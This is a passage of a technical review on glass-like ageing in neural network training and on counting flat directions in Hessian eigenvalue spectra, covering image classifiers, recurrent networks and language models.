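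The decay of the overlap looks more like that of a glass, but it is weak evidence of glassy behaviour. The overlap fell as about t^(−0.48), and both a simplified theory of glass-forming liquids and ordinary diffusion predict t^(−0.5). After a time t, a diffusing weight has typically moved a distance proportional to √t, so the chance of finding it within a small fixed distance of its start falls as 1/√t. Kerr Winter and Janssen's own formula for freely diffusing weights also closely matched one of their high-temperature curves at short and intermediate times.

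They found another exponent near −0.5 in how the final overlap of networks with weight decay depended on temperature. In this case they tested a simple bowl-shaped loss with no neural network, got the same exponent, and concluded that the exponent was not a sign of a glass.

At low temperatures, the MNIST networks had two groups of weights, one of which moved much further than the other. On CIFAR-10, the same split appeared in the smaller networks and in those with weight decay, but not in the larger ones. A minority of the weights can therefore account for most of an average such as Δ. The number of weights in the more mobile group does not give the number of flat directions, because a flat direction usually combines many weights.

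### What weight decay does to a plateau

Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the loss. If the penalty is (c/2)|w|², it adds c to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. An exactly flat direction then has curvature c, so it still counts as flat if c is below the chosen threshold. But only one or a few points on the old plateau still have the lowest penalised loss. In Kerr Winter and Janssen's experiments, weight decay removed both the zero-loss plateaus and the transition at 0.18 weights per example. Above c ≈ 0.03, the penalty pulled all the weights to zero.

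The effect of weight decay on displacement depends on how long the run lasts. The penalty pulls a weight back over about 1/(ηc) steps. With c = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, this takes 100,000 steps, short enough to show up in the measurements. At high temperatures, the displacement of these networks did eventually grow more slowly than diffusion predicts. With c = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the pull takes about a million steps, so in a run of 100,000 steps it would reduce the random spread along a flat direction by less than a tenth. Weak regularisation can therefore remove every exactly flat direction without noticeably changing the displacement curves.

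### Recurrent networks that learn Bach chorales

Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, looked for ageing in recurrent networks that were close to being just large enough to fit their data. Neurons in a recurrent network also receive signals from the previous time step, which gives the network a memory. The networks learned to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales, which contain 4,597 chord changes in total. Hertz and Tyrcha varied the number of hidden layers and the width w, which is the number of neurons in each layer.

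For a given depth and target loss, the learning time grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c), where w is the network's width and w_c is the width below which it never reaches the target. With two hidden layers and a target of 0.01 bits per output, w_c was about 64. By this formula, a network of width 69 needs about twice as long as one of width 74. The same pattern appeared with a different set of chorales, and with another loss function and no batch noise.

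Extra width gives a network more surplus weights, and so more flat directions once it fits its data. Yet the wider networks learned faster, so more flat directions don't necessarily slow training, although this compares different networks rather than stages of one run.

Hertz and Tyrcha looked for ageing in three networks of different widths, each with two hidden layers. The network of width 30 was too narrow to fit the data, the one of width 68 was close to the threshold for fitting it, and the one of width 90 was above that threshold. They saved the weights at five points between 200,000 and 3.2 million steps and measured how far each network moved from each point. Their plots measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so the waiting times before the saved points run from 80 to 1,280. These numbers imply a constant learning rate of 0.0004, so a falling learning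 rate can't have caused the slowdown.

Hertz and Tyrcha also improved on the 2018 noise correction, which used the noise level at the start of each measurement. They updated the noise level every 10,000 steps and divided each new increment of displacement by the current value. In their networks, the noise mostly grew during training, so the correction lowers the later curves. If part of the movement is a steady descent that doesn't depend on noise, the correction could make the ageing look stronger than it is.

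In the network of width 30, the curves for different waiting times nearly coincided at long times when plotted against t/t_w. A network twice as old took about twice as long to move the same distance, a stronger slowdown than the factor of 1.6 in the MNIST networks of Herrera Segura and colleagues. The network of width 68 behaved similarly except at the longest waiting time. At width 90, the curves roughly coincided for short waiting times but clearly separated at waiting times of 640 and 1,280. Around those times, the loss was making its final approach to its lowest value, so ageing again ended as learning finished.

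At short times, the curves for different waiting times coincided at all three widths. The 2018 team had seen this only in the glass and in the network with ten hidden neurons, which suggested that it was a sign of trapping. Finding it at width 90 weakens that interpretation, although the data are noisy and this network is only moderately over-parametrised. Hertz and Tyrcha compare it to the "caging" that they say Kerr Winter and Janssen found, but the revised version of Kerr Winter and Janssen's paper reports no caging.

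| Study | Noise | Networks too small to fit the data | Networks large enough to fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Dynamics* | Batches | Ageing | Ageing until the loss nears zero |
| Herrera Segura and colleagues | Batches | Ageing | Not tested |
| Kerr Winter and Janssen | Constant temperature | Ageing at low temperature | None, but measured only after the descent |
| Hertz and Tyrcha | Batches | Ageing | Ageing until learning is nearly finished |

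Hertz and Tyrcha acknowledge that the analogy with glasses doesn't explain why these networks take so long to finish learning. In the spin-glass models they use, a system on the easy side of the transition should relax simply and not age. But the network of width 90 aged for much of its run, and its loss fell as a power of time. They point out that the theory only covers waiting times longer than any relaxation time in the system, and that these networks reach such times only when learning is over.

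### Nudging a run at different moments

A displacement curve tracks one network through time. Another way to study the landscape is to copy a network, change the copy slightly, and train both on the same batches in the same order, so that any later difference between them must come from the change.

If the loss surface in this experiment were a fixed quadratic, each step would multiply the difference between the copies by 1 − ηλ along a direction of curvature λ, where η is the learning rate. The copies would move closer together where the curvature is positive and the learning rate is not too large, and would stay the same distance apart in a flat direction. They would separate only if the surface curved downwards or the steps overshot. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, a difference of 10⁻⁷ would grow to 1 in about 330 steps.

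Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran the experiment on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. When they changed the weights by only 10⁻⁷ early in training, the two copies ended up giving different answers on many test images. The loss also rose along the straight line between their weights, so the copies had reached separate low-loss regions, at least along that line. The same change later in training had far less effect. The early sensitivity, which they call the chaos effect, ended at around step 2,500 in VGG-16 and somewhere between steps 100 and 500 in ResNet-20.

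*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured the change in sensitivity more finely by varying the size of the nudge. In a ResNet-20, altering a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to separate regions. After just 0.5% of training, the same nudges had much less effect. After half of training, only a nudge about 10% as large as the initial weights made a difference. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly made the start of training more stable, but did not remove the sensitivity.

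These results rule out a single fixed bowl as a description of early training, because two copies in a stable bowl can't drift apart. Constant negative curvature doesn't fit either, because it would make the distance between the copies grow exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues found that it didn't. "Chaos" is therefore a loose description of early training. The later, slow stage is harder to interpret, since copies that stay together could be in a bowl with unchanging curvature or in one that is becoming flatter.

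At the start of training, nudges in a random direction and nudges along a batch's gradient both separated the copies. Later, the networks withstood random nudges better than gradient nudges of the same size. This may be because most directions are flat and gradients point mainly along the few steep ones, but the experiment doesn't measure curvature, so there could be other explanations.

### Change continues after the sensitive stage

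Zhou and colleagues also asked how much a network still changes once it has become stable. They used the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entries measure, for each pair of training examples, how strongly a training step on one changes the output on the other. To calculate an entry, one multiplies the gradients of the two outputs weight by weight and adds up the results.

The kernel changed greatly in early training. Later in training, the difference between the kernel at a reference step, such as step 2,000 or 8,000, and subsequent kernels grew for a while and then levelled off. This is called the cone effect, because the kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of angles.

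To see whether this limited change in the kernel was useful, they switched some runs to linearised training, in which the kernel stays fixed and the network's outputs can only change as a linear function of its weights. Networks generally did better on test images when the switch came later, especially after step 2,000. They were therefore still learning in ways that a fixed kernel would prevent.

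The cone effect implies that the fixed bowl used to explain slow training can only be an approximation, even late in training. With a squared-error loss, a network with linearised outputs has an exactly quadratic loss and a constant Hessian. A changing kernel means that the outputs aren't exactly linear in the weights. But the cone measurement compares the kernel's direction, not its overall size. It can't show whether the curvatures are rising or falling, or how many are close to zero.

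### Slow movement before late generalisation

In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly starts getting them right. Chan, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), using a one-layer transformer that learned to calculate (x² + y) mod 67, the remainder after dividing x² + y by 67. They averaged their results over 20 runs, each with 10,000 passes through the training data.

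The distance the weights moved in 20 passes fell from about 1 to about 0.01 during the first 100 passes, by which time the network had memorised its training examples. It kept falling, to about 0.0001 by the end of training. The network reached 99% accuracy on new examples after about 3,000 passes, and the movement kept slowing long after that, so slow movement is not specific to the memorising stage.

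Chan and colleagues tested for ageing by training copies of a network that each received tiny random perturbations. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stayed about equally similar during memorisation, and drifted further apart once the network generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes remained almost identical for a long time. Chan and colleagues interpret this dependence on waiting time as glass-like ageing. The same dependence appeared in the nudging experiments on image classifiers, where copies made early separated and copies made later stayed together. However, a stable bowl in the loss landscape would also keep the later copies together, even if the dynamics were not glassy. The measurement also compares two copies at the same moment, so it is not directly comparable with Δ, which compares one network at two moments.

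The shape of the path is more informative about flat directions. Chan and colleagues compared the path's length with the straight-line distance covered. Doubling the length of a straight path doubles this distance, but doubling the length of a random walk increases it by a factor of only about 1.4. During memorisation, the path was almost straight, so the weights seem to have moved steadily in one direction rather than diffusing over a flat region as in the late stage of the 2018 experiments. Either a gentle slope or weight decay can produce this steady movement. The training method, AdamW, also rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so the speed of the movement is a poor measure of the landscape's steepness.

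Chan and colleagues tested whether the network was stuck by swapping random pairs of weights within a layer whenever the network's path became too straight. With these swaps, it generalised after about 650 passes. Large random noise also made it generalise sooner. Disturbing the weights can therefore shorten the delay, but a swap is a drastic change. They accepted any swap that left the loss no higher than at the start of training, so the network may have generalised sooner because it partly started over, rather than because the swaps freed it from a glassy state.

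### Layers that slow down at different rates

Averaging over a whole network can also hide differences between its layers. In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 2,000 images. They simulated the network like a collection of atoms at a very low temperature. Each hidden neuron's activity could vary freely, with an energy penalty when it did not match the signals from the layer before. When they copied the resulting weights into an ordinary network, it classified up to about 98% of test images correctly.

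The layers near the input and output changed most slowly. In a network ten neurons wide, the activity in layers 3 to 5 took longer to lose its memory of earlier states as the waiting time increased, but only up to a waiting time of about 10,000 steps. In the other layers, at long waiting times, the memory lasted beyond the end of the 500,000-step simulation. Huang and colleagues call the fast layers liquid and the slow ones solid. The weights showed a similar pattern. Making the network deeper than ten layers added only liquid layers.

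This is probably because the images fix one end of the network and the labels fix the other, while the middle has more freedom. A displacement curve for the whole network would mix layers that have stopped ageing with layers that have not. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training, where the input and the weights directly determine the neurons' activity. The network was also very narrow for the number of images.

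### The missing measurements on language models

There appears to be no published study that measures displacement at a series of waiting times in a transformer trained on language. The closest is probably by Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, who compared saved versions of Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They measured the angle between the weights at different points in training and found that larger models followed paths with less variation in direction. Given the lengths |w₁| and |w₂| of two weight vectors and the angle θ between them, the displacement is

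Δ = (|w₁|² + |w₂|² − 2|w₁||w₂| cos θ)/M

so such data could in principle reveal ageing. A proper test would also need the noise level at each point and a constant learning rate. Singh and colleagues show why the learning rate matters with an image classifier, ResNet50. Its path divided into three clear stages, with boundaries exactly where the training schedule cut the learning rate.

Nudging experiments on language models so far cover only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model MultiBERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training. On two of the tasks, the version with the most training was the most sensitive to nudges. More training also reduced stability in some tests with OLMo, a larger language model, whereas it had made image classifiers more stable. Copies of the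 image classifiers that ended further apart also had a higher loss between them, but the fine-tuned language models showed little or no such link. Displacement, if someone measured it in a language model, might therefore be a poor guide to the landscape between two points.

Researchers have now reported evidence of ageing in image classifiers, recurrent networks and tiny networks with hardly any minima, but they explain it differently. Hertz and Tyrcha see a spin-glass phase in networks that are too small, while Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that such networks get caught in basins at low temperature. Neither study tracked the Hessian's eigenvalues alongside the displacement. The box plots by Herrera Segura and colleagues come closest to linking the two, but they cover only networks with too few weights. The idea that a growing number of flat directions causes the ageing in large networks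 is still an inference from how the weights move.

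## Counting flat directions in the Hessian

The most direct way to test whether flat directions accumulate is to compute the Hessian's eigenvalues at several points in a training run and count how many are below a fixed threshold each time. Researchers can do this exactly for small networks and approximately for large ones. In the published spectra (full sets of eigenvalues), most directions are close to flat. However, few studies follow the spectrum through a run, and those that do show little sign of a steady increase in the number of flat directions.

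### Exact spectra of small networks

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues calculated every eigenvalue of the Hessian for a network with about 5,000 weights, at its random starting point and after training.

The calculation uses Hessian-vector products. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and software can compute this in the time it takes to compute a few gradients, without storing the matrix. If v is 1 for one weight and 0 for all the others, the product is one column of the Hessian. So 5,000 products give all 25 million entries, and a standard routine then finds the eigenvalues. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding errors hide eigenvalues smaller than roughly 10⁻¹⁵ of the largest. The main limit is network size, because a network with ten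 times as many weights needs a hundred times the memory and about a thousand times the computing time.

After training, most of the eigenvalues formed a bulk close to zero, with a few large outliers. Sagun and colleagues trained networks to sort artificial data into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, and the number of outliers matched the number of classes each time. They also widened a network from 10 to 70 hidden units while training it on the same 1,000 handwritten digits. The largest eigenvalues hardly changed, and the extra weights only added to the bulk. The share of flat directions therefore depends heavily on network size, so a figure such as 99% may reflect surplus weights more than training.

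The study's two snapshots can't show whether flat directions built up steadily or appeared in the first few steps. Sagun and colleagues also mention earlier measurements that found near-zero eigenvalues at a random starting point, before any training.

### Why the count might grow

Sagun and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts. For a network with one output and n training examples,

H = (1/n) Σ ℓ″ᵢ ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇²fᵢ

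where fᵢ is the output on example i, and ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the output.

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton part. Each example adds at most one curved direction to it, so with 5,000 weights and 1,000 examples, at least 4,000 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. This is true at every point in training, whereas Cooper's theorem applies only at zero loss. The second sum, the residual part, can add positive or negative curvature in these flat directions. For a squared-error loss, ℓ′ᵢ is proportional to the difference between the output and the target, so this part shrinks as the network fits its data.

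This gives a reason to expect flat directions to accumulate, because directions whose curvature came only from the residual part should become flat as the errors shrink. This happens even in the two-weight loss (x₁x₂ − 1)². If both weights start at 0.5, gradient descent keeps them equal as they increase towards 1.

| Both weights | Curvature when one weight rises and the other falls | Curvature when both rise together |
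|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

One direction becomes exactly flat by the end, but this doesn't slow training because the weights never move along it. They move along the other direction, which becomes steeper. So proving that the number of flat directions increases would not show that the network still has to learn along them.

### Estimating the spectrum of a large network

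The Hessian of a network with 150 million weights is far too large to store. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) and *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) instead used Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the spectrum from a limited number of Hessian-vector products.

1. Pick a random direction of length 1.
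2. Multiply it by the Hessian, remove the components of the result that lie along directions already used, and rescale what remains to length 1. This is the next direction.
3. Repeat this m times. At each step, record the curvature along the current direction and the length of the remainder before rescaling.
4. Put the curvatures on the diagonal of an m × m matrix and the lengths on either side of the diagonal. Then find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this small matrix exactly.

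Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector estimates the fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues in that group. This works because a random direction in a very large space points about equally along every eigenvector. If the small matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.002 with an estimated fraction of 0.3, a network with 150 million weights has roughly 45 million directions with curvatures around 0.002.

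The method finds the largest eigenvalues first because each multiplication amplifies them most. It needs many steps to separate the small ones. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. They ran 1,200 steps, and they report that earlier runs on language models with up to 10 billion weights used only 10 to 20.

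| Spectra | Lanczos steps | Smallest eigenvalue resolved, as a fraction of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language models | 10 to 20 | 1/100 to 1/400 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| Papyan, main spectra | 128 | 1/16,000 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 |

These are best cases. Negative eigenvalues also take up steps, and Meterez and colleagues estimate that this roughly halves the effective number of steps, which would raise their limit to about 1/360,000. Ghorbani and colleagues blurred each eigenvalue into a bell curve about 0.003 wide, so their plots can't distinguish a curvature of 0.001 from one of 0.00001.

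Rounding errors also cause the directions to slowly stop being perpendicular, and the method then finds the same eigenvalue several times. Papyan accepted these "ghost" eigenvalues to save memory and found that the spectrum's overall shape was still accurate in tests on artificial matrices. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps unless they stored every direction and kept removing the overlap between them. For one checkpoint, the stored directions filled 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors. Too few steps can also produce features that aren't in the true spectrum. Papyan attributes a gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ in one computed spectrum to the number of steps.

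Memory is a particular difficulty for the largest models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) approximates each Hessian-vector product from two gradients, taken a small distance ε apart on either side of the current weights:

Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)) / 2ε

This adds an error to every product, in addition to the ghosts. A spectrum from 20 steps can show a bulk and some outliers at any model size. But it can't distinguish a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature from one with a millionth, and counting flat directions depends on that distinction.

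ReLU networks have a problem that more steps can't fix. The output of a ReLU is a straight line with a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and standard software computes it as zero there too. Arjevani gives the example of a single unit with output max(0, x − w), where x follows a standard normal distribution. For each x, the software finds no curvature with respect to w. Yet the average output over all x is a smooth function of w, with a curvature of about 0.40 at w = 0. Changing w by a realistic amount moves many examples across their kinks, which the software doesn't account for. Measured spectra of ReLU networks may therefore make the surface that training crosses look flatter than it is.

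### What happens to the bulk during training

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian's full spectrum through training, mainly in ResNet-32, an image classifier with 460,000 weights. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at random initialization but disappeared within the first 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. The spectrum then kept roughly the same shape, with more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues close to zero. The same pattern appeared in other image classifiers with at least ten million weights.

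In a network of this size, 0.01% of the eigenvalues is 46 directions. The near-zero share had almost no room to grow after the first 1% of training, so at this resolution it can't be increasing steadily through the long, slow part of the run. Directions inside the bulk could still be getting flatter. At a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 0.003 takes about 3,300 steps to relax, and one with a curvature of 0.00003 takes about 330,000. A shift from 0.003 to 0.00003 would slow training a great deal, but both values are in the same blurred peak.

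The near-zero peak did grow once, later in training, when the learning rate dropped at step 40,000. The density of eigenvalues then fell everywhere except in a tiny region around zero. The learning rate drop triggered this flattening, so it can't explain the slowdown in the 2018 experiments, which kept the learning rate constant.

Papyan's measurements give more support to the idea that flattening and slow learning go together. Papyan trained VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the Gauss–Newton and residual parts of the Hessian separately. Relative to the residual part, the Gauss–Newton part grew to a peak and then shrank until it was negligible. The peak came at about the epoch (one pass through the training data) when the training error went from falling quickly to falling slowly. This held across training sets of different sizes.

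The outliers came from the Gauss–Newton part, so the steepest directions were losing curvature, at least relative to the rest, as learning slowed. But this doesn't show that either change caused the other. Papyan's networks used the logarithmic loss, whose curvature and gradient both shrink as a network becomes more confident. Growing confidence would therefore flatten the landscape and slow the error's decline together, even if neither affected the other. The measurement also concerns the amount of curvature in the steep directions rather than the number of flat ones.

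Papyan's results also conflict with the argument by Sagun and colleagues that the residual part becomes small enough to ignore. In VGG11 it was never negligible, and most of the training Hessian's bulk came from it. The residual part does seem to fade in networks that can fit their data closely. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) tested this with a network of 6,220 weights and 500 handwritten digits. The sum of the negative eigenvalues, which only the residual part can produce, was proportional to the training loss. Ghorbani and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 that could not reach zero loss on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. At the end of training, its negative eigenvalues still added up to almost as much as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449). Any accumulation that depends on the errors vanishing should therefore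 be weaker in models that never fit their data exactly, such as most large language models.

### How a few steep directions can slow training

Together, near-zero eigenvalues matter a good deal. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's signals using the current batch's statistics), eigenvalues in a small region around zero made up almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. Training has to make progress in those directions to reach a low loss.

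Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the outliers make this slow. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, limits the learning rate. At that limit, gradient descent takes about 350 steps to halve the distance to the minimum along a direction with a thousandth of that curvature. If λ₁ grows tenfold and the learning rate has to fall by the same factor, the same direction takes 3,500 steps, although its own curvature is unchanged. Without batch normalisation, almost all of the gradient also lay in the ten or so directions of highest curvature, nearly perpendicular to the path towards the final weights.

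To test this, the team trained two versions of ResNet-32 that differed only in whether batch normalisation used statistics from each batch or from the whole training set. The version with whole-set statistics had strong outliers and trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both, so the slowdown must have involved the rest of the spectrum or how the gradient lined up with it. The experiment compares two networks rather than two stages of one run, but it shows that flat directions can slow training without becoming more numerous.

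### The count depends on the threshold

The exact threshold for counting a direction as flat hardly matters when there is a clear gap between flat and steep directions. Some small classifiers have such a gap, between the outlier eigenvalues and the bulk, but many networks don't.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained small recurrent networks, each with 4,611 weights, to remember the last signal on each of three channels. After training, the Hessian had a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero, with no gap between them, so the number of directions counted as flat depended on the cut-off. Across their experiments, including those on larger networks, they used cut-offs ranging from a thousandth to a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue.

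They also calculated a participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which needs no threshold. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. The ratio averaged 23.2 for the recurrent networks, but it mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, so this doesn't mean that the other 4,588 directions were flat. If 4,611 eigenvalues fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio would be about 49, even though 1,000 of them would be at least a thousandth of the largest.

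These spectra come only from trained networks, so they provide no evidence about accumulation. They are also for a different loss, which measures how far the outputs move from those of the trained network. That loss is exactly zero at the trained weights, so its Hessian has no residual part there. The experiment does show that flatness is local, since even a direction with an eigenvalue of zero can curve upwards further out. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues moved the weights a long way through flat directions while keeping the error on the memory task below 0.01, but they had to correct the weights after each step and recalculate the flat directions from time to time.

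The same 1/i pattern shows what a threshold does in a network with 150 million weights.

| Threshold, as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Directions at or above it | Share that counts as flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9993% |
| 1/100,000 | 100,000 | 99.93% |
| 1/10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 93.3% |

Changing the threshold by a factor of 100 changes the number of steep directions by the same factor, while the percentage of flat directions stays near 100% in the first two rows. The number of steep directions is therefore more informative than the percentage of flat ones.

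A threshold set relative to the largest eigenvalue can count more directions as flat even when their curvature hasn't changed. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, and the largest then climbs from 10 to 100 while the others stay the same. A threshold of a thousandth of the largest rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the number of directions at or above it falls from 1,000 to 100, and the other 900 now count as flat. This is a realistic risk because the largest eigenvalue (the sharpness) often rises during training.

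*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) instead treats the bulk as noise and defines a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is no higher than the bulk's upper edge. This definition works for identifying which directions carry information about the data, but not for counting flat directions over time, because the edge moves whenever the bulk widens or narrows.

For training speed, the natural threshold for counting a direction as flat is a curvature of 1/(ηt), the same limit that applied to diffusion. This threshold falls as t grows, so a direction that is too flat to matter in the first 1,000 steps may matter a great deal over 100,000.

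### A language model at three points in training

The most detailed spectra of a language model so far come from Meterez and colleagues. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights, or 168 million including the layers that convert words to numbers and back, on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Separate runs used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences, and they estimated the spectrum after 10%, 50% and 100% of each run. They used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps as AdamW does, so they measured the Hessian both with and without this scaling.

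In the runs with smaller batches, the spectrum had two parts. The largest 8,000 or so eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the model's vocabulary, belonged mostly to the last layer, which produces a score for each token. Image classifiers have about one outlier eigenvalue per class, and this looks like the same pattern with thousands of classes. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail that fell as a power of their rank i, roughly as 1/i^0.96 for the Gauss–Newton part and 1/i^0.65 for the full Hessian. The tail had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's scaling, and its directions were spread over all types of layer.

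Neither curve has a natural cutoff for counting directions, and any count depends strongly on the exponent. As a rough illustration, if each power law held from the top of the spectrum, about 160,000 directions would have at least a hundred-thousandth of the largest curvature for the Gauss–Newton matrix, compared with about 49 million for the full Hessian.

None of the spectra changed significantly between the halfway point and the end of training. This is the clearest evidence against flat directions accumulating steadily in a language model. If the number of flat directions had kept growing, the tail would have dropped or become steeper.

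The measurements can't rule out changes among the smallest eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues compared a section of the tail from about the 100,000th eigenvalue to the 10 millionth, and more than 90% of the eigenvalues lie below it. In plain gradient descent at the largest stable learning rate, a direction at the limit of the method's resolution would need about 720,000 steps to relax. Changes below the compared section would therefore probably have had little effect on the run with batches of 64, which lasted about 46,000 steps. Directions this flat could matter more in the run with one sequence per batch, which lasted nearly 3 million steps.

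Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether training needs a changing landscape to slow down. Meterez and colleagues froze the landscape at a checkpoint by replacing the loss with a quadratic bowl, whose curvature came from the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. They then trained on the bowl for another 10% of the run and compared the result with the real run. With batches of 64, a bowl from the 80% checkpoint predicted the fall in loss to within 10% of its true size for the next 5.2% of training, and a bowl from the 90% checkpoint did so for 8.4%. A bowl can't gain flat directions, so late in training the loss can follow its actual course without new flat directions appearing. However, the learning rate was falling in these runs, which by itself affects the speed of training. When the team kept it constant, the frozen bowls tracked the real run very poorly.

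Bowls from earlier checkpoints failed almost at once, even the one from the 50% checkpoint, which is odd if the spectrum had already settled by then. One possible explanation is that the eigenvalues stayed the same while their eigenvectors rotated. The number of flat directions would then stay constant while the directions themselves changed, and counting eigenvalues would not detect the change.

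The evidence about the period from 10% to 50% of training is weaker. The early bowls failed quickly, which suggests that the landscape was changing quickly, and Meterez and colleagues think that terms beyond the quadratic matter more at this stage. But a bowl can fail because the real surface is becoming flatter, steeper or simply different, so its failure doesn't show whether flat directions were accumulating. Three checkpoints are also too few to show when a change happened within a stage. To test whether flat directions accumulate in language models, it would be best to study the first half of training, with many more checkpoints and a constant learning rate.

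The same spectra do support the idea that flat directions hold back progress. For a quadratic loss, the loss still to be removed along a direction is the squared slope divided by twice the curvature. When directions were ranked from most to least curved, this quantity fell very slowly with rank i at the end of training, as about 1/i^0.1 to 1/i^0.2 for the Gauss–Newton part. With an exponent of 0.15, the most curved 1% of directions would hold only about 2% of the remaining loss. So most of the remaining loss lay in a huge number of gently curved directions, each contributing very little.

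### Flat directions that exist from the start

Several mathematical results explain why so many eigenvalues are close to zero, and most of them apply from the first training step. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) analyses extremely wide networks. In this limit, the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training and determines the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. If the network has one output, the number of eigenvalues of this part that are exactly zero is at least the number of weights minus the number of examples throughout training. The kernels of real networks change during training, so this result is only a starting point for understanding them.

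Flat directions are easier to count in linear networks, which have no activation functions. A linear network with 100 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs has 22,000 weights, but it can only multiply its input by a 100 × 10 matrix, so most directions of weight change leave its output the same. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) finds that at most 1,000 of the Hessian's eigenvalues can be non-zero, using an approximation that improves as training progresses. The sizes of these non-zero eigenvalues depend on the squares of the factors by which each layer stretches its input, so they grow as the weights grow.

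*Depth, Not Data* (2026) extends the count to deep linear networks whose weight matrices have rank r, so that only r independent combinations of the input pass through. If training changes how strongly each combination passes but not the combinations themselves, the Gauss–Newton part has (d₀ + d_L − r)r non-zero eigenvalues, where d₀ and d_L are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a rank of 10, there are 1,900. This number doesn't depend on training time, so training changes only the sizes of these eigenvalues, though some could still fall below a threshold without reaching zero.

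Symmetry produces zero eigenvalues in non-linear networks too. The logarithmic loss depends only on the differences between a classifier's scores, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Increasing all the weights from one neuron in the last hidden layer to the scores by the same amount is therefore a flat direction. Arjevani proves that a classifier with h such neurons has at least h zero eigenvalues at every point in weight space. If each score also has a bias, raising all the biases together adds one more. With 512 neurons, this symmetry gives 513 zero eigenvalues, far fewer than the millions of near-zero eigenvalues in a modern network.

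Other zeros are far more numerous. Arjevani analyses a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d neurons in each hidden layer, trained to reproduce a simple function. Throughout one region of weight space, almost every point has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues, whatever the loss. One family of perfect solutions has at least d(d + 2). For d = 100, these lower bounds are 9,900 and 10,200 out of 20,301 eigenvalues. The true difference could be larger, but most of the guaranteed zeros are present long before the network reaches a solution. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, removes the 9,900 exact zeros in that region, although nearly flat directions may remain.

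The direction that became flat in the two-weight example comes from a different symmetry, in which one weight doubles while the other halves. Symmetries of this kind guarantee a zero eigenvalue only where the slope of the loss is zero, so they add flat directions as training converges. But according to Arjevani, they usually account for a vanishing fraction of all zero eigenvalues.

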